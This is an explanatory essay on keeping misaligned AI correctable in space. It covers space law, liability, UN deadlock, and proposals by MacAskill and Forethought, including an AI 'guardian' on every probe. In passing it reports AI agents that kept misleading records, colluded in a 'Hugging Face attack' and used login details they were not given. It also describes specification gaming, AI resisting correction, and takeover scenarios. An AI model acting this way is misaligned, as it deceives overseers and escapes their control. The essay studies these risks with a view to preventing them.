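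The history of spaceflight partly supports the view that adoption will be slow, since no interplanetary mission repeated Remote Agent's experiment for more than a decade. But programmers adopted coding agents within months, and the US government approved Starmind in less than a year. Slow adoption would also do little to prevent passive loss of control, since people can also become dependent on a system gradually over decades.

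Large settlements in space may be a long way off whatever happens to AI. NASA plans to spend about $20 billion over seven years on a base at the Moon's south pole, but in *How do we settle the final frontier?*, Salter (2026) calls it an outpost rather than a settlement because government employees will staff it on rotation, like the space station. In *A City on Mars* (2023), Kelly and Zach Weinersmith note that nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity. These are good reasons to doubt that many people will live in space soon, but they do not apply to machines. The longer people take to solve such problems, the more likely it is that machines will build the first industries there without people.

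The philosopher David Thorstad questions something else in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023): whether a high risk of extinction makes reducing it more valuable. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Surviving the present century is then worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and all later ones. An effort that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its value is

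*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether that risk is 1% or 50%, because the risk cancels out of the calculation. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway. Such a cut is worth half a century at a risk of 2% per century, but only a twentieth of a century at 20%.

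The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gives an expected 1,000 more centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, adds 20. People who think reducing AI risk has enormous value therefore need a reason to expect much safer centuries afterwards. Space settlement is one reason they often give, so the dispute between Ord and Rendall over whether AI could follow people to other planets matters here. Aligned AI that guarded against later dangers would be another reason. Thorstad's argument weakens the claim that the far future makes every small reduction in risk enormously valuable, but it doesn't make a 20% risk acceptable, since the people alive now would still lose their lives.

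### Why agreement proves little

In both scenarios and the economic model, competition pushes people to hand over control too early, and a mistake at that point would be very hard to correct. Many of the surveyed researchers also take the danger seriously. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be because the sources are not all independent. Several of the same people wrote both scenarios. Growiec and Prettner start from Bostrom's arguments about instrumental convergence and from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. They assume that a takeover is irreversible, so their results cannot confirm that it would be. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a separate set of scenarios that includes one in which funding for AI dries up, drew on informal feedback from existing projects such as AI 2027. The surveyed researchers may also have read the same arguments.

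Suppose a source is twice as likely to warn of a danger when it is real as when it is not. Five independent warnings would multiply the odds that the danger is real by 32, but if four of the sources had only repeated the first, the odds would just double. For this literature the multiplier is somewhere in between, because each group checked parts of the argument itself. Another scenario by the same authors would add little evidence, much less than a long-running test of whether AI agents keep the same aim across tasks and pass it on when they help train a successor.

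## Law and proposals for keeping correction possible

If someone discovers that an AI system in space is pursuing the wrong objective, they need the authority to order a correction, and the system has to accept the order. Space law already gives governments considerable authority, but it does much less to ensure that an order would work, because diplomats wrote the main treaties in the 1960s and 1970s for machines that followed human commands.

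### Who has to supervise an autonomous craft

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basis of space law. Article VI makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, whose activities need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate government. A working group of the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) studied how the article applies to AI. IISL's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) calls the article innovative because international law does not usually make governments responsible for what private companies do. The US government, which approved the Starmind fleet in November, is responsible for SpaceX's activities in space and must supervise them.

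The treaty does not define supervision, however. It could mean reading a yearly report or keeping an operator on duty who can stop the craft. "Continuing" also has no end date, which matters for a probe on its way to another star. A strict reading would bar a country from authorising a probe it had no means of correcting, while a loose reading would only require it to listen to the probe's messages, even if any order sent in reply would arrive years too late.

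The treaty also does not define which government is the appropriate one. The IISL group imagines a communications satellite that one country operates, with AI from a company in a second country, a cloud server in a third and a data centre in a fourth. The group's members disagreed about which country should supervise the satellite. One argued that the developer's country could be responsible, because it is probably the only one able to oversee software maintenance and updates. Others favoured the country that deploys and controls the satellite. Both governments might have to act in an emergency, since the operator can order the satellite to stop but perhaps only the developer can give it a better objective. Neither government would prepare for such an emergency if each assumed that the other was in charge.

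A government could also have to pay for damage by a machine it can no longer command, because a *launching state* remains one permanently, even if a foreign company buys the craft in orbit. The term covers any country that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Countries can reduce this problem by agreement. Luxembourg told a United Nations meeting in April 2026 that it had concluded such an agreement with the United Kingdom for the transfer of a satellite. The IISL group recommends that liability pass to the new operator, who is in the best position to manage the risk.

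The definition is harder to apply when no person decides to launch. The IISL group asks what would happen if an AI system concluded that a new satellite was needed, ordered it and bought the launch. Self-replicating probes would be an even harder case, because their copies could leave an asteroid without any government, company or launch site taking part. The treaties don't assign responsibility for such copies, but governments could agree to treat every copy as belonging to the country that launched the first probe, which would give that country a strong reason to be careful.

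### A collision that follows from the objective

Suppose a company in country A operates a craft that collects dead satellites. The craft's software comes from a developer in country B and is scored on the number of objects collected per kilogram of fuel. Detours around working satellites use fuel, so over several months in orbit the software learns to pass closer to them. Eventually the craft hits a satellite that belongs to country C. The software was following its objective, and no part of the craft had failed.

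Under the Liability Convention of 1972, liability for the same mistake depends on where the damage happens. If wreckage from the collision fell on a house in country C, liability would be absolute, and C would only have to show that the craft caused the damage. To claim for damage to the satellite, C must also prove that a launching state, or somebody for whom that state is responsible, was at fault. Finding a government to claim against is fairly easy, because C can choose country A, which procured the launch, or the country from which the rocket took off. Country B would probably not count as a launching state just because its company wrote the software.

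Proving fault is much harder. Company A could say that the software kept a safe distance when the company tested it before launch. The developer could say that the close passes came from what the software learned later. In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) write that when a system adapts to new conditions, investigators may be unable to tell whether a decision came from its original design or from later behaviour that its makers could not have expected. This is even harder if the system is a *black box*, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them.

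The operator also holds most of the evidence. Claimants already have trouble establishing what happened in orbit, and an advanced AI system's records might also be misleading, as some of the agents' records were in the Hugging Face attack. Country C would then need measurements from its own satellite or independent radar to check the craft's records.

Some lawyers think AI adds little new here. On this view, which the IISL study also sets out, an AI failure is like any other software fault, and ordinary product liability law can deal with bad programming, poor training data or a chip damaged by radiation. This works well for malfunctions. In the collector's case, C's lawyers would have to argue that the score itself was defective. Their argument would be reasonable, because an engineer could foresee that a score which counts fuel and ignores near misses would reward near misses. As specification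 gaming becomes better known, failing to test for it should look more careless.

The case of DART, which could not receive commands, suggests another way to establish fault. Its target was another American satellite, but if it had been foreign, its owner could have argued that launching a craft nobody could stop was itself a fault. The Convention has no clause that moves the burden of proof to the defendant, as the IISL study notes, but governments could write a new agreement that presumes fault unless the operator produces trustworthy records and evidence that it had tested a way to stop the craft. Operators would then have a financial reason to keep correction possible.

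Even an improved liability rule would have a limited effect on misalignment. It deters companies and governments, so it works only while they still control the software. It compensates for physical damage but can't recall a self-copying probe. The Convention also excludes damage to a launching state's own nationals, so it would give settlers no claim against their own government if the habitat it launched harmed them. Contracts might not help them either. The IISL study gives an example of a software licence in which the supplier accepts no liability and the customer agrees not to rely solely on the AI for critical decisions, which people could hardly avoid if their air supply depended on the software.

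### Slow progress at the United Nations

No binding rules explicitly cover the use of AI in space, according to Bratu and Azcárate Ortega. General rules still apply, including the duty to supervise and the duty to take account of other countries' interests. In Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega's *AI in Outer Space* (2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Azcárate Ortega compares the Outer Space Treaty to a national constitution, which sets out principles and leaves the details to other laws. She says that countries have so far held little dedicated discussion of AI in space, although she expects it to come up in a UN working group on preventing an arms race there.

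The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is the main UN forum for civilian space law. The agenda for its legal subcommittee's April 2026 meeting, given in UNOOSA's *Legal Subcommittee* (2026), covers space traffic, debris, mining and small satellites but has no item on AI. When the chair reached proposals for new items, only Russia spoke, and it opposed adding any, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*).

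Supervision did come up at the meeting, in connection with small satellites. Panama said that continuing supervision is difficult for countries with limited resources, and South Africa said that many countries need help turning their obligations into a workable national system. A government that struggles to supervise a university's first satellite would find it much harder to supervise an AI-run mine.

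The full committee's session in June was even less productive. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that the committee could not agree on its own report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. Any one of its 110 members can block a decision, because it decides by consensus. A group of experts also failed to agree on recommendations about sharing satellite operators' contact details and checking for possible collisions. The UN's space office, short of money and staff, is struggling to keep its register of space objects up to date. Contact details and a current register are basic requirements for correction, because a government that sees a craft behaving dangerously has to know whose it is and whom to call.

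New requirements are therefore more likely to come first from national regulators, who can attach conditions to a licence without waiting for 110 countries. The IISL group suggests re-evaluating the rules for AI in space every 12 to 24 months, with interim reviews. That would be quick for treaty law but slow for a self-building industry, which would grow to seven times its size in 24 months at the rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury model. Regulators could instead require a review whenever an industry doubles in size.

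### Keeping people in charge

In 2021, NASA published a framework for the ethical use of AI, under which AI should be fair, explainable and transparent, accountable, secure and safe, centred on people and beneficial to society, and scientifically and technically robust. Other agencies and private companies could adopt the same principles. Adoption by companies would matter because they now operate most satellites.

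NASA's principles would help people notice a misaligned system, but they do less to ensure that people could still correct it. An explainable controller is easier to check, and robust testing might reveal a bad objective before launch. But the principles do not specify a stop command, say who must be able to send it, or require anyone to test it against a system that might resist. The framework also says that people must remain in charge at the current state of AI, but that future advances could lead NASA to reconsider. That is sensible if later systems prove trustworthy, but it also means the principle could lapse when systems are most capable and a mistake about their goals would be hardest to reverse.

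Azcárate Ortega distinguishes a person "in the loop", who takes part in every step of a decision, from one "on the loop", who oversees the process from further away. The IISL group supports meaningful human control of autonomous systems but acknowledges that communication delays can make real-time intervention impractical. In a Mars settlement, a resident could be in the loop, but a specialist on Earth could only be on it. Relying on automation can weaken the resident's judgement, so a regulation that only required a human to approve each action might not keep correction possible in practice. Regulators would learn more from a yearly drill in which residents had to notice a planted fault, overrule the software and run the air system themselves.

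### Waiting before expanding

A different approach is to postpone the steps that would be hardest to undo. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill argues for delaying widespread settlement and large-scale resource extraction in space. Like Stone, he fears that a temporary lead in collecting the Sun's energy could become permanent dominance. He also points out that nearly all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the Solar System, so an early division of them could matter for a very long time. He warns that his proposals are early ideas and that many could be mistaken.

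MacAskill suggests that restrictions could take effect only once a certain condition is met, such as AI beginning to improve itself very rapidly or the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule more readily because it would not restrict them today. But they would have little time to act once the condition was met. If Earth's economy stayed the same size, a space economy that started at 1% of it and doubled every year would match it in under seven years, or in under seven months if it doubled every month. Governments would have to agree beforehand on the inspectors, the penalties and how to measure the space economy.

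He also proposes that new space laws and treaties include a clause allowing travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or with proof that the purpose is scientific and not to acquire resources. For misalignment, a mission's equipment may matter more than its purpose. A scientific probe that could copy itself might do as much damage as a commercial one, so the clause would be more useful if it also covered self-replication.

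In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues for a much longer delay. He thinks humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then enter a *long reflection*, a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible. Life and science would continue meanwhile, but people would wait to settle distant galaxies.

Delaying space settlement would lose only a tiny share of the resources within reach, even though Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost with each century of delay is enormous. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of the reachable part out of range each year, so a delay of 10,000 years would lose one part in 500,000. If the extra time reduced the chance of sending out AI with the wrong goal by even one percentage point, the gain would far outweigh the loss, at least for someone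 who values the far future in proportion to its size.

Delay also makes correction easier, because as long as every machine is in the Solar System, a message reaches it within hours and people can send another craft after it. This does not help if the AI on Earth is already misaligned and beyond control. More subtly, misaligned AI advisers could shape the reflection itself, so that people freely chose the future the AI preferred. People would need ways of checking their advisers' arguments that did not depend on the same AI.

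A long delay would also need enforcement, because otherwise one company that launched early could take what everyone else had left alone. But an institution strong enough to prevent every launch for 10,000 years would be very hard to remove, which is the kind of lock-in the delay is meant to avoid. A delay of several decades, which governments could extend, seems more realistic.

### Agreements that expire

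MacAskill proposes making agreements explicitly temporary to avoid the danger of permanent institutions. Any major new law or institution would end after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people voted to renew it. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. The period could also depend on how much computing AI systems had done. If they worked 50 times as fast as people, they would do the equivalent of 1,000 years of human work in 20 calendar years, and a law could be badly out of date long before it expired.

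He also gives a successful example, Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Countries set it up under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Intelsat shows that governments can start a large space project and renegotiate its rules afterwards, but they did not have to deal with an AI that might resist the changes.

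Permissions should expire by default, while restrictions on irreversible steps should stay in force until people decide to lift them. If a licence to operate an AI-run mine lapses, the operator has to stop. But if a ban on interstellar probes lapses because governments cannot agree to renew it, anyone may launch, and the result could be irreversible. The choice of default would matter a great deal with a committee that cannot agree on its own agenda.

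A misaligned system would not stop just because its licence had expired, but engineers could build the expiry into the machine, so that its thrusters or factories worked only with a code that people renewed every year. A mine could shut down safely without the code, but a habitat's air supply could not, so its designers would need a simpler backup controller to take over. The AI would also have to be unable to get the codes itself. AI agents have already found and used login details they were not meant to have, so the lock would need independent hardware, and skilled testers would need to try repeatedly to break it.

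### A guardian on every probe

None of these measures would work well across interstellar distances, where a regulator may learn of a violation centuries after it happens. Forethought's proposal, published in August 2026, tries to solve this by putting an enforcer, called a "nightwatchman", on every probe. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends people against attack.

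The proposal responds to what Forethought calls galactic anarchy, in which every settlement governs itself and nobody can punish any of them in time. If star systems are easy to defend, most could live in peace, but a single system might still harm all the others. It could start a race for unclaimed resources in which everyone wastes energy on ever faster probes. It could create enormous suffering behind unbreakable defences. It might even trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical process that would destroy all matter in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought argues that across billions of galaxies, some settlement would eventually do one of these things, even if the risk from each settlement was very small.

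Under the proposal, every probe that leaves the Solar System would carry a superintelligent AI with a short list of rules to enforce. The rules would protect property, forbid anything that could destroy the universe and forbid the creation of astronomical suffering. The guardian would work roughly as follows:

1. When the probe starts to build a colony, the guardian makes sure that it remains stronger than anyone else there. It monitors heavy industry and any new superintelligence that the colonists create.
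2. It checks how the colony uses its computers and other resources, and stops activities that would break the rules.
3. It prevents any new probe from leaving without a copy of the guardian aboard.
4. It receives changes to the rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. The guardian could also enforce contracts they chose to make with distant settlements. Without a guardian, a person near Earth might keep a promise to somebody in the Andromeda galaxy for two million years before learning that the other person had cheated.

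Updates would be slow. If the settled region had a radius of 500 light years and its government sat in the middle, a proposal would take 500 years to reach the edge, the votes another 500 to come back, and the result 500 more to go out. One change would therefore take at least 1,500 years. Until the result had reached everyone, guardians in different places would enforce different versions of the rules. A warning of a new danger could go out without a vote and reach the edge in 500 years, but somebody would have to decide in advance who could send one and how the guardians would recognise a forgery.

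How much the proposal would help depends on which AI is misaligned. If the guardian works properly but the AI that runs the colony does not, the guardian would stop that AI from conquering other systems or sending out unguarded probes, which would confine the damage to one star. That would be a major improvement on an uncontrolled self-replicating probe, but it might do little for the colonists. An AI that let their homes decay to produce more metal might not break any of the rules. The designers could instruct the guardian to replace the colony's AI whenever the residents asked, but this would give the guardian a much wider role than Forethought intends.

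If the guardian itself is misaligned, it can use its strength to overpower the colonists, prevent them from building a rival and put a copy of itself on every departing ship. It could ignore new rules it received from home, and nobody nearby would be able to make it obey. A wrong goal in the guardian would therefore be about as permanent as anything people could build. The proposal's protection against misalignment elsewhere depends completely on the alignment of this one system.

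### Forethought's own objections

Forethought acknowledges that the plan would lock in a code. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, while one that was too narrow or too easy to change would let a dangerous settlement get around it. Forethought recommends reflecting carefully before settling on a final version, and perhaps waiting until technology has nearly stopped advancing, when people would know which dangers the guardians had to prevent. It argues that the alternatives could lock in more, for example by letting an AI ruler make every important decision in each star system.

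Identical guardians could also share a flaw. Different designs would reduce the chance that they all failed together, but each extra design would raise the chance that at least one failed, and one failure could be enough to destroy everything. The table assumes that each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw and that the flaws are independent.

| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
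|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 63% | Practically zero |

Which column matters depends on how much damage physics allows a single rogue system to do. If it could destroy the universe, the middle column shows the danger, and one very well-tested design is best. If it could ruin only its own settlement, many designs are safer, because some settlements would almost certainly survive.

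Majority voting can protect a probe's stored goal from copying errors. It would also ease this trade-off if each probe carried three different guardians and two had to agree. But one company might build all three with similar training, and then their flaws would not be independent. The guardians might also work together against their instructions, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

The guardians would also need extensive surveillance, possibly of every large industrial site, and some people would find life under it less free and less worth living. Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies so far apart that a disaster in one could no longer reach another. Only a small fraction of all future lives would then be under surveillance, but nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering after the shutdown.

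Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely defined tasks, but present methods are very far from this. Researchers have proved that small neural networks will dock a simulated spacecraft safely, but a superintelligence would be vastly larger, and nobody has defined astronomical suffering formally enough to use in a proof. Forethought also thinks people should not let colonists leave to govern themselves entirely. If both positions are right, no colonising probe should leave until the guarantees exist.

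### Would superintelligence sweep the rules aside?

All these proposals face the objection that superintelligence will make present-day rules irrelevant. Whoever controls it could ignore a treaty that nobody else was strong enough to enforce, and a misaligned AI that had already taken over would have no reason to comply with one. Governments do not seem to be preparing such rules. MacAskill thinks they regard very rapid expansion into space within the next 10 to 30 years as extremely unlikely.

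He replies that early discussion can set the starting point for later negotiations. When countries suddenly have to decide who may use the asteroids or launch probes to other stars, they will have little time, and a proposal they already know will have an advantage over a new one. Small details of wording could also matter. The Outer Space Treaty refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", which makes the rest of the Solar System sound like an afterthought, although it contains far more resources than the Moon.

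Legal rules could affect whether a hostile AI takeover happens, though they would not help after one. People will decide which AI systems to put in charge of spacecraft, what those systems may control and whether to launch machines that nobody can recall. They will make many of these decisions while governments can still enforce the law. A treaty would also help an AI system that respected human wishes, because the system could consult it to find out what people had agreed to instead of guessing.

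Bad rules could persist for the same reason. If countries get used to letting whoever arrives first keep what they take, that practice could become the starting point for dividing the galaxy. Regulators can reduce this risk by starting with rules that would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. For example, they could require a yearly test of the command that shuts down a satellite fleet's computers while the satellites keep steering. The test would protect other operators from ordinary software faults and show whether people could still stop the fleet if its objectives turned out to be wrong.
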